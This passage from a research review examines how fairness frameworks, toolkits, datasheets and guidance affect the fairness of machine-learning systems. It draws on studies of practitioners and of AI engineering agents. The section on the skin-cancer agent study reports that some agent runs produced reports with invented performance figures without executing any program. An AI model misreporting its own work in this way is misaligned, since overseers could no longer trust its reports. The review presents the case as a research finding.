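Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied how teams make these choices for their own products. They interviewed managers from ten teams at three technology companies, and seven of those teams went on to two 90-minute workshops where they planned a disaggregated evaluation. Thirty-three practitioners took part in total. Each team in the workshops decided what good performance meant, how to measure it, which groups might get worse results and what data it would need. The products included a fraud detector, a tool that identified skills in CVs, and several systems that predicted or summarised text.

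A few teams had a standard metric, such as the share of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong, but most did not. One team working on text prediction usually counted how often users accepted a suggestion, but a member objected that "usage is not a success metric". Four teams created new metrics but had trouble agreeing on whether to use them.

The fraud team had a deeper conflict between its fraud specialists, who wanted the strictest possible model, and the business side, which did not want to flag almost every client. One member said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The two sides eventually agreed on how to measure overall performance, but the team could not choose a fairness metric without consulting them again. The team's manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric", referring to the money-transfer company rather than the people whose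 payments the model might wrongly label as fraud.

Choosing groups caused even more discussion. Every team listed more groups than one evaluation could cover and had to set priorities. Participants suggested ranking groups by the severity of the harm, the ease of getting data, the ease of fixing the gap, the risk of bad publicity or the company's target markets. These criteria favour different groups. On one team, a member mentioned British English speakers because a gap affecting them would be quick to fix. A colleague ranked speakers of African American English higher because the harm to them and the bad publicity would both be worse.

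Most teams had little contact with the people their systems affected, so they relied on their own experience. Several considered asking colleagues for demographic data, though one participant noted that this would cover only "people who type like us". Some wanted their company to issue a list of groups that every team had to consider. A list would make teams more consistent, but Madaio and colleagues doubt that one list could suit every product and country.

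Each team worked on a different product, so some variety in their choices was appropriate. The disagreements within teams are better evidence that the steps don't determine the result. The result may also depend on which professions are on the team. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies and found that different disciplines assess fairness with metrics that may be incompatible.

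### What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

Software toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 calculate the metrics but leave the choice to the user. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, gave 11 practitioners the same task. All of them had faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit. They used records of about 650 Portuguese secondary-school students to build a model that predicted who needed extra tutoring. They then explored both toolkits and used one to look for and correct unfairness, while thinking aloud.

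Nine of the 11 practitioners considered sex a sensitive characteristic. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair in the same way, by removing or ignoring sensitive characteristics, which rarely works. None of the seven checked whether other variables could act as proxies for those characteristics.

The toolkits also influenced what the models predicted. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. A team that sorts students into "needs tutoring" and "doesn't" has to choose a cut-off, and the gap between groups can depend on where it falls. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive characteristic might imply.

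In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 30 practitioners the same task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had already used one of the two toolkits studied. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, then received a tutorial and a similar task. They began to discuss unfair predictions only after the tutorial. The toolkit may have prompted this, but the researchers had also questioned them at length, and some participants found the discussion more helpful than the toolkit.

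Twelve of the 30 participants calculated every metric the toolkits offered without considering what each one meant, and accepted a model once certain values, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good enough. Six of the ten newcomers did this, but only two of the 11 most experienced participants did. All ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged their options according to the specific case. That suggests training matters more than the tool, although people who seek out such contact may already be more careful.

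*Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025) also reports on 30 interviews, possibly the same ones, and finds no common standard in developers' concerns and practices.

### Multiverse analysis

When a team publishes a single gap, readers can't tell how much the number depends on the team's choices. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, shows them. The analyst lists the defensible options for every decision and repeats the analysis for every combination. The table of six loan comparisons is a very small multiverse, with three metrics and two ways of splitting applicants by age.

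In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built a much larger set of models from American census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They measured fairness between racial groups with the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gap in catch rates and the gap in false positive rates. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

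The study began with nine decisions about the model's design, such as which algorithm to use, whether to leave out race, and where to set the cut-off. Each had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations. The models covered the whole range of fairness scores from 0 to 1, and these scores were only weakly related to accuracy. A team may therefore be able to find a fairer model that performs about as well. The most influential decision was how to divide the records between training and testing, which few teams would think of as a fairness decision. It explained about 38% of the variation in fairness scores, and its interaction with the cut-off explained another 31%.

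The researchers then varied only the evaluation of each model. They compared either all racial groups separately or white people with everyone else. They kept or dropped any groups that the training data had left out. They used either all the test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of San Francisco. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations per model and 1,720,320 scores in total.

For 94.51% of the models, the score moved by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model scored 1.000, the worst possible, when the researchers compared every group in the full test data, but 0, the best possible, under another evaluation.

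Careful teams would probably disagree less than these figures suggest. The multiverse included options that Simson and colleagues advise against, such as dropping small racial groups. Some groups were also tiny, the smallest making up about 0.01% of the data. If a subset contains only two insured people from a group, that group's catch rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The metric is the largest gap between any two groups, so a handful of people can determine the score. A team could avoid much of this by setting a minimum group size and publishing margins of error.

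A team that wants a good score can still use the remaining freedom to get one, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". The invented bank could calculate all six gaps and publish only the 4.3-point gap in default rates among approved applicants. That figure would be correct, but nobody outside the bank would know about the 23.1-point gap in approval rates.

### Ways to limit the choice

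A decision tree like the one in Amsterdam's handbook replaces a long list of metrics with a few questions. If the bank compares how often the model selects people from each group, the gap is 13.5 points and the model fails. If the bank instead compares mistakes and treats a loan as a form of help, it looks at reliable applicants, where the gap is 8.9 points and the model passes. Two teams can therefore follow the tree correctly and reach opposite verdicts, though a reader can see where they diverged. The tree also doesn't settle whether to split applicants at 25 or 30. Neither toolkit study asked participants to follow a tree, so neither shows whether a tree would have made their choices more alike.

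A team can also fix its criteria before it sees any results, as Singapore's method and the ISO/IEC specification on unwanted bias require. To prevent fairness hacking, the team has to specify more than a metric and a limit. If the bank writes down only that it will compare reliable applicants and allow a gap of ten points, it can still choose the age split that lets the model pass. It should also fix the age split, the test data and the treatment of small groups in advance. This stops a team from choosing a flattering result afterwards, but two teams can still commit to different criteria.

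Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the variants. This takes little computation for a finished model, because none of the 28 evaluations requires retraining. Exploring design decisions takes more computation, but a random 1% of the combinations, about 614 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions. The researchers did not test whether publishing all the variants changes how teams behave.

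Publishing everything may not help a team decide, since calculating every metric didn't help the 12 practitioners in the toolkit studies who took their toolkits at face value. Combining the two remedies would work better. The team would commit to one main criterion and explain it, then publish the other variants so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on that choice.

### Asking the people affected

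Affected people could also choose the fairness metric themselves. In *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), 18 people without AI training assessed a model that rated borrowers' credit. Each learned about eight metrics in an individual session, ranked their three favourites and set limits. They then met in teams to negotiate a shared metric. The researchers conclude that the process helps people express and negotiate their preferences. They set out to learn what individuals prefer and how a team resolves its differences, not whether separate teams choose the same metric.

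When people set their own fairness criteria, they choose very different ones. In a 2025 study, Luo and colleagues asked 26 people to assess the same credit model. Participants considered many characteristics that the law doesn't protect and matched different metrics to different characteristics. The limits they set varied but were stricter than those experts usually set. In the 200 test cases, the gap between groups ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the characteristic and the metric, so whether the model passed could easily depend on these choices.

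Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, went further and let 18 people invent their own criteria. Participants described fairness in their own words, then turned their ideas into something measurable with an interactive tool and help from a researcher. They produced 47 criteria for the same credit model:

| Type of criterion | Number | Example |
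|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Among people with good credit, the model recognises unskilled workers as often as others |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | Changing a person's sex never changes the rating, and men and women get good ratings equally often |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Among people with bad credit and short loans, foreign workers get good ratings as often as others |
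| A rule about what the model uses | 18 | The model does not use sex, foreign-worker status or telephone |

Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric concerned a legally protected characteristic. Ten of the 18 rules about what the model uses required leaving something out. Such rules don't deal with proxies, but one participant also asked why a lender needed to collect such data at all. That objection concerns privacy as well as unequal results and is reasonable even if removing the data doesn't close any gap. But a bank that never records its customers' sex can't easily check whether it treats women worse.

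Consulting affected people makes a criterion more legitimate, but it probably won't make teams more consistent. Two banks that each consulted 18 customers could easily end up with different criteria. They would also need a rule for combining the answers, and participants disagreed about that too. Some wanted a set number of criteria to pass, two wanted all of them to pass, and others cared only about their top priorities. All three studies used small samples and the same credit-rating scenario, and no participant's own loan depended on the result.

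### Generative models

Most of these metrics assume that each case involves one person from a known group and has a correct outcome. A bank, for example, eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but a chatbot's answer often has no single correct version, so a team can't count errors until someone has defined a bad answer.

It is also less clear whose group membership matters. A tool that summarises meetings might misunderstand people with certain accents, leave out what women said, or describe an absent colleague in stereotypes. Testing for each of these problems requires different data and comparisons. Some of the product teams that Madaio and colleagues studied had this difficulty. A manager working on text summaries did not know what speakers of a particular social dialect would want from the system. A member of a text-prediction team had no expertise in most of the languages the product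 supported.

Even a simple number can be ambiguous. Suppose speakers of a minority dialect accept 30% of a writing tool's suggestions and other users accept 40%. After an update, both groups accept 40%. This is an improvement if the tool has learned the dialect, but not if those speakers have given up writing in it.

Swapping "he" for "she" in a request is a good fairness test for a job reference, which should not depend on sex. It works less well for medical advice, where the best answer may differ between men and women. If a user asks an image generator for ten pictures of nurses, the model could show equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions in the profession. Both are defensible, and a team has to choose one before it can measure whether the model's pictures are fair.

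Because a generative model can also answer the same request differently each time, the team must decide which requests to test, how often to repeat them and who judges the answers. A multiverse analysis would have to vary all these choices. The evidence from the product teams predates ChatGPT and concerns tools with fairly narrow purposes. The difficulties are probably greater for a general chatbot, whose developers can't list all its uses.

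### How to test agreement directly

None of these studies gave several development teams the same framework and the same system and measured how often they reached the same result. The study by Balayn and colleagues comes closest, but its participants worked alone with a toolkit, and the researchers described the participants' practices without calculating a rate of agreement. Simson and colleagues cite a social-science experiment that offers a model, in which many researchers analysed the same data and reached strikingly different results.

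A similar test of a fairness framework would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two teams each assess the same 20 systems. Both pass 11 of them, both fail 3, and they disagree on 6, so they agree 70% of the time. However, each team passes 14 of the 20, and two teams that passed systems at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

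kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) here, or about 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The researchers should also record which groups and metrics each team chose, because two teams can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Some of the systems should have a known flaw, such as a label that measures cost instead of illness, because agreement alone would give a perfect score to teams that all made the same mistake.

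## Experiments that gave engineers guidance, reminders or documentation

Most frameworks consist of reminders, advice and documents, and researchers can test those parts without persuading a company to adopt a whole framework. They give one part to some engineers, withhold it from others and compare the results. Such experiments are rare, and the largest dates from 2019.

### A prediction task for 400 engineers

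*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Roughly 80% were on a university bootcamp and did the task as a graded assignment. More than half of the bootcamp participants had already graduated, and 31% had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The other 20% or so were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience.

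Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict how well people do in mathematics from facts that might appear on a job application. The training data came from an OECD survey of adults' skills. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 other people, which gave 8.2 million predictions. Everyone in the survey had taken a standardised test, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score.

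They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Skewed | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Skewed | The reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples |

According to the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's *Biased Programmers?* (2019), the skewed data matched the stereotype that women are worse at maths. The researchers also randomly varied the rewards within each group, giving students one of two pass marks to reach and one of two amounts of extra credit to earn.

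Cowgill and colleagues looked for bias by comparing the predictions with the true scores and by running the algorithms on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. They conclude that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions, and that engineers with representative data produced less biased algorithms.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance and not their bias. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a group of women really score 260 on average, and four engineers in each condition predict that average:

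| | Predictions | Average prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 220, 240, 260, 280 | 250 | 600 |
| Reminder | 240, 245, 255, 260 | 250 | 162.5 |

The reminder reduces the squared error by almost three-quarters because the engineers' predictions vary less. On average, the predictions for these women are still ten points too low. An employer using one of these algorithms would be less likely to get a very bad one, but women as a group would be no better off.

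Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the guidance is weak evidence that it works, since they may simply have been better engineers. In the registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua anticipated that programmers might not understand the techniques, or might ignore or misapply them.

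The published four-page summary gives no margins of error and only one effect size, which concerns the engineers' effort. It shows which kinds of help worked better, but not whether the reminder's benefit was large enough to matter to an employer. It refers readers to a longer manuscript for the full results.

### Why better data helped most

An algorithm learns the patterns in its training data. Suppose half of all women would pass a maths test, but only 30 of the 100 women in the training data did. Even a careful engineer who fits a model closely to that data will produce one that underrates women. Reweighting could correct this by counting each woman who passed 50/30 (1.67) times and each of the others 50/70 (0.71) times. Representative data wouldn't need this correction, but an engineer with skewed data can calculate the weights only by knowing that the true pass rate is a half, which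 can't be worked out from that data.

Engineers with better data also spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to the rewards, because an extra hour improves an algorithm more when the data is good. Cowgill and colleagues attribute one-third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort and the rest to the data itself. This split is less certain than the comparison between the groups because the engineers chose their own hours.

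The engineers' own characteristics seemed to matter less. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. (Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provided little evidence about them.) But two men's prediction errors tended to resemble each other, and averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. This supports having mixed teams, though the usual argument for them is that women will notice bias that men miss.

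The experiment covers only one cause of unfairness. Its label was a real test score, so the engineers never had to deal with a label that measured the wrong thing. The hospital algorithm had that problem because it predicted cost instead of illness, and better sampling would not have corrected it.

### Datasheets and model cards

Engineers often work with data that someone else collected, and they may not know that it is skewed. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru and colleagues, proposes that every dataset come with a document about its origins and limits. The name comes from electronics, where components have sheets that list their characteristics and recommended uses. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists the seven subjects that a datasheet covers. For the invented bank's trial loans, the entries might read:

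| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To find out who repays a small personal loan |
| Composition | 1,000 applicants, 400 of them under 30 |
| Collection process | The bank approved everyone, whatever their score |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | "Repaid" means that the customer paid back the whole loan on time |
| Uses | Personal loans, but not mortgages |
| Distribution | The bank's own modelling teams only |
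| Maintenance | The credit department adds a new sample every year |

The entry on data collection is the most useful one here. For the bank's older records, it would show that the data left out everyone the bank had refused. An engineer who looked only at the records could easily miss that.

A model card is a similar document for a finished model. It describes what the model is for, how well it performs for different groups and where people shouldn't use it. The bank's card would show that the model that doesn't use age approves 80% of reliable applicants under 30 and 89% of older ones. According to Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), researchers proposed model cards partly in response to systematic errors that were discovered only after models were in use.

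Both documents have two possible benefits. Writing one may make its author think, and reading one may alert the next user.

### Whether a datasheet helps engineers notice a problem

Boyd tested whether readers benefit in a study of 23 engineers, who had 3.5 years' experience on average. Each worked alone for about 25 minutes on an invented request from a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. About 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, an imbalance likely to make the software less accurate for women and people who are not white.

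Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random. It stated that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. It did not mention other problems, such as shoppers' privacy or the idea of predicting crime from behaviour. All the engineers thought aloud as they worked. Boyd recorded when they first mentioned an ethical issue and then interviewed them, asking directly about ethics only at the end.

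| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven of 11 is better than four of 12, but if datasheets made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The engineers' behaviour gives some further evidence that datasheets helped. Four of the seven mentioned their first issue while reading the datasheet, and the only person who never mentioned an issue was also the only one who didn't open it. One engineer joked that most of the document was irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

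The datasheet described two of the problems, so some engineers noticed a problem just by reading about it. But in three of the six cases where the datasheet prompted an engineer to notice an issue, the engineer was reading a technical passage, such as how the photographs had been selected. The experiment also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

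A direct question was also effective. Every engineer without a datasheet had named an issue by the end of the interview, which suggests that they knew about such problems but didn't think of them as part of the job. A manager who asks about ethics at the right meeting might therefore help a team a good deal. Asking takes much less work than writing a datasheet, but it doesn't tell the team how the data was collected.

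### From noticing to acting

The engineers made too few decisions without prompting for Boyd to compare the two groups. Their answers in the interviews show how little noticing a problem settles. Asked what mix of faces the training data should have, four wanted it to match the shops' customers or locations and four wanted equal numbers from each group. Two suggested the population of the United States, and one the population of criminals. Only two looked for whatever mix would make the software about equally accurate for everyone. (Some gave more than one answer.)

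The engineers also proposed different remedies. Many suggested collecting more photographs. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, but one of them then realised that facial features differ too. Many had raised privacy concerns, but only two suggested doing anything about them. One engineer considered stopping the project.

They also disagreed about which mistakes were worse. Two engineers worried about what a false accusation could do to a shopper, while another, who had a datasheet, thought that missing a thief would cost more. Their disagreement is about what the shops owe their customers, which a document about the data can't settle.

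Four engineers proposed replacing the photographs altogether, and all four had a datasheet. Better data helped a lot in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, so this may be the most promising result in the study, though it rests on very few people.

There is less evidence that writing a datasheet makes people think about fairness. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports on 14 practitioners at a large technology company who answered questions taken from datasheets. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI and wanted as much of the work as possible automated. Automation would save time, but it would also remove a chance for practitioners to stop and think.

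### A code of ethics and stories of harm

In an experiment, McNamara and colleagues found that the ACM's code of ethics had no significant effect on how students and professional developers answered software dilemmas. The researchers also tracked whether the students opened or spent time on the page with the code. The result did not change when they left out two students who had barely looked at it.

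One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. Willingness was therefore about five percentage points higher among those who saw the code, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way. This rules out a large improvement on this dilemma but not a modest one.

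Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would write the software, but 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so this doesn't show that the story changed anyone's mind. McNamara and colleagues suggested that researchers study whether infamous cases could influence developers.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tested a version of that idea on people with little interest in responsible AI ("RAI"). They first observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation, where data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates. One team filled them in afterwards just to show clients it had complied. The researchers concluded that a lack of motivation was a bigger obstacle than a lack of guidance.

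They therefore built a system that uses language models to write stories about harm that a team's own product might cause. In one story, software that schedules repairs keeps postponing maintenance on a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours. They called the stories "sticky" and wanted them to be concrete, severe and surprising.

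In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. These ratios could be large simply because the comparison group did very little. The stories are also fictional, and a vivid one could draw a team's attention to an unlikely harm while they overlook a bad label. A fair test would also check whether the harms people listed were plausible and whether they led to changes in the product.

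### AI assistants for assessing harm

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, did have experts judge what participants wrote. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and proposed remedies for the risks. Some teams had an AI assistant that offered hints on request, sorted ideas into groups and found reports of real incidents. The teams discussed either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating kidneys to transplant patients. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with standard errors:

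| | Chatbot, no assistant | Chatbot, assistant | Kidneys, no assistant | Kidneys, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, risks and remedies listed | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |
| Plausibility of risks | 3.56 ± 0.05 | 3.86 ± 0.10 | 3.65 ± 0.09 | 3.70 ± 0.17 |
| Plausibility of remedies | 3.31 ± 0.05 | 3.94 ± 0.11 | 3.56 ± 0.10 | 3.70 ± 0.19 |
| Effectiveness of remedies | 3.40 ± 0.05 | 3.67 ± 0.11 | 3.68 ± 0.07 | 3.85 ± 0.19 |

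The assistant helped with the chatbot, which most people can easily imagine using. For the kidney system, the teams listed more ideas, but the quality of the ideas hardly changed. Govers and colleagues report that the remedies for this system were significantly more effective, but the standard errors make that unconvincing. The kidney result matters more than the chatbot result because hospitals and banks need help most with specialised systems.

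Even the chatbot result is less certain than the standard errors suggest. The ten workshops covered ten combinations of system, brainstorming method and assistance, apparently with one workshop for each, so a single talkative group could have produced much of the difference. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the chatbot, so it did not simply do the teams' work. However, one participant said that people became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure.

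The assistant also made people who discussed the chatbot less anxious about it and more willing to recommend it. That could be a drawback, because they had just listed more risks than the other teams and nobody had yet dealt with any of them.

*Privy* (2025) reports a similar comparison for privacy. Twelve practitioners assessed risks with an AI-assisted tool and 12 with a plain template. Privacy experts rated the AI-assisted assessments more highly, but the two groups of practitioners found their versions about equally useful and easy to use. Users' ratings of a framework may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the work they produce with it.

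### Fairness guidance for AI engineers

AI agents can now build a prediction model from raw data and a short request, so researchers can also test guidance on them. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build models that detect skin cancer in photographs. They used four versions of the request and ran each agent seven times on each:

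1. A dermatologist's plain request, with no mention of fairness.
2. The same request, with an instruction to be fair towards skin tone.
3. A specific metric as well, namely the gap in performance between light and dark skin.
4. Suggested methods as well, such as reweighting.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They tested the models on 656 separate photographs chosen to include light and dark skin equally.

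More specific instructions changed the programs AIDE wrote but did not make its models fairer. With the first two requests, none of the programs measured or tried to improve fairness across skin tones. Three of seven did when the request included the metric, and all seven did when it included the suggested methods. For people with the darkest skin, AIDE's models often did little better than guessing, and reweighting could not make up for that. MLZero followed the instructions less often and did worse overall.

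A team that checked only whether the agent had carried out the recommended steps would have given the last seven programs full marks. Relying on the agent's own report could have been worse, because before the researchers fixed a bug in AIDE, some runs produced reports with invented performance figures without successfully executing any program.

Human experts designed more accurate and fairer models than the agents did. One of the fairest was trained on data without duplicate and faulty images, and its designers decided when to stop training based on both overall performance and the gap between groups. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which newer models have long surpassed, and they did only one task. Current agents might build better models from the same instructions, but someone would still have to test those models on people with dark skin.

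### Comparing the experiments

The experiments differ most in how close their measurements come to the fairness of a working system:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | Code of ethics | Stated choices in dilemmas |
| Boyd | Datasheet | Noticing ethical issues |
| Nahar and colleagues | Type of story | Time spent and harms identified |
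| Govers and colleagues | AI assistant | Quality of ideas and participants' attitudes |
| *Privy* | AI assistant | Quality of privacy assessments |
| Cowgill and colleagues | Data, reminder, guidance and rewards | Errors and bias of finished algorithms |
| Richter and colleagues | Detail of fairness instructions | Accuracy and fairness of finished models |

Prompts and guidance produced their largest gains in the number of harms people identified. In the two experiments that tested finished models, reminders and instructions did little or nothing on average to reduce bias. One likely reason is that people can name a harm in a few minutes, but correcting it may require better data, technical skill and agreement on what would be fair.

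The two model-building experiments may also understate what guidance can do, because their engineers and agents had to use the data they received, while a team at work can sometimes collect more. If using a framework led a company to collect more data, that might reduce bias by more than the framework's technical advice would, but none of the experiments here tested a whole framework in a working company.

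## How the frameworks compare, who uses them and how they have been tested

Most of the frameworks contain much the same technical advice, which is that a team should describe its system, measure how it treats different groups and keep checking it after launch. They differ more in who makes the decisions.

Most frameworks leave the checking to the people who build the system. Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, assign it to other employees of the same company. Their audit has five stages. In scoping, the auditors review what the system is for and which of the company's ethical principles it might breach. In mapping, they identify and interview the people building it. In artifact collection, they gather the project's documents, such as datasheets and model cards, and note what is missing. In testing, they try to make the system fail and rate how likely and how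 serious each failure would be. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors don't have to meet the product team's deadline, but they still work for the company and judge the system by the company's own principles.

| Framework | First step | Who sets the fairness criterion | Role of affected people | Power to stop | Monitoring | Best evidence |
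|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's checklist | Describe the system and ask whether it should exist | The team | Team asks for their views at several stages | Team considers aborting | Regular reviews | Practitioners' opinions |
| Microsoft's 2022 Standard | Impact assessment, which reviewers must approve | The team, within set goals | Recommended | Covers systems unfit for their purpose | Compulsory | Counts of reviews |
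| Singapore's Veritas method | Define the scope | The system's owners | Optional | Not assigned | Part E | Pilots, as participants describe them |
| India's standard | Risk questionnaire | The organisation and its assessor | No set role | Assessor can refuse a certificate | Periodic recertification | Trials on public datasets |
| Fair CRISP-DM | Identify the people with an interest | The team, with those people | Help to define fairness | Not assigned | Watch for changes and retrain | None |
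| Chicago Booth's playbook | List every algorithm | The organisation | Seats on a committee | Organisation suspends what it can't correct | Scheduled audits | 84% smaller racial gap on stored data |
| Amsterdam's handbook | Ask whether the problem needs a model | The team, with a decision tree | Consulted throughout | Not assigned | Staff record errors and complaints | A failed pilot of a similar process |
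| Internal audit | Review the purpose and the principles at risk | The company, through its principles | Little | Managers decide | Mostly before launch | An invented example |

The organisation that builds or owns a system almost always chooses the standard that the system must meet. Under IEEE 7003, for example, the team and its managers decide which biases count as harmful. Fair CRISP-DM involves more people in the choice, but its creators never tried it with a team. Estonia's method has the clearest rule on stopping a system, because it requires one person with the authority to accept risks to sign the decision to deploy or withdraw it.

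The evidence in the last column is too varied to rank the frameworks. The Chicago Booth researchers measured the largest improvement, but they achieved it before they wrote the playbook. The only result from live decisions about people comes from Amsterdam. That result was bad, and the project may never have used the handbook. A hospital that doubts its label still has good reason to start with the playbook, but the case is weaker for a bank whose label is sound but whose model makes more mistakes about one group.

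### Use in companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025 and covered privacy, safety and other concerns as well as fairness. The review excluded studies of public bodies alone, so it provides little evidence about cities like Amsterdam.

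In studies before 2022, researchers often had to introduce participants to fairness toolkits and guidelines they had never heard of. Developers found bias "by happenstance" or raised it in casual conversations at work. In studies since 2023, many participants already used toolkits such as Fairlearn, and some had adapted published guidelines to their own work. Some companies had set up regular procedures for fairness testing, and a few judged staff partly on the quality of their documentation.

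Most of this comparison is between different people in different years, so part of the change may reflect whom the researchers recruited. Stronger evidence includes a study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The interviews showed a broad shift in attitudes towards treating AI ethics as important, though the practitioners may not have changed what they built.

Deng and colleagues also overstate what the 2024 study of Microsoft's fairness checklist shows. They cite it as evidence that practitioners "actively customized" the checklist's items and built them into their work, and they call this a notable shift from earlier findings. But only three of the study's 13 participants had ever used the checklist, so most were describing what their teams might do.

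Although use of the frameworks has grown, more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give fairness work lower priority than other AI development. Teams had too few staff and often had to fit fairness tests into timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. These problems were worse at start-ups than at large firms. More than 120 papers also found that even people responsible for fairness work often lacked the training to do it well, and more than 100 found the available guidance too abstract. A survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines because these didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

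These findings are compatible with growing use, because a company can install a toolkit without giving anyone time to act on its results. The totals combine papers from 2019 with papers from 2025, so they can't show whether the problem is getting better.

The review counts papers, so its figures also don't show what share of companies use a framework. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants each, and people who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia, although Singapore and India have published two of the most detailed frameworks. The review gives conflicting figures for the United States, reporting in one place that about 80% of the papers include American participants and in another that only 38% recruited there.

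Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which publishes the checklist and created Fairlearn. All nine have written papers that qualified for the review. They therefore know the field unusually well, but they also have a stake in concluding that such tools are catching on. They discuss the obstacles prominently, which suggests that they didn't look only for favorable evidence.

Model cards can be checked more directly because many are public. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three-quarters of the cards described the model's training, but sections on limitations and on evaluation each appeared in fewer than one in five. A reader would look in those two sections to find out whether a model works equally well for different groups.

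Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately. This increase gives developers a self-interested reason to fill in the card, but it doesn't show that anyone who read one chose a fairer model.

### New York's compulsory audits

In many of the studies, practitioners used the threat of regulation to persuade managers to pay for fairness work. New York City made one kind of fairness check compulsory.

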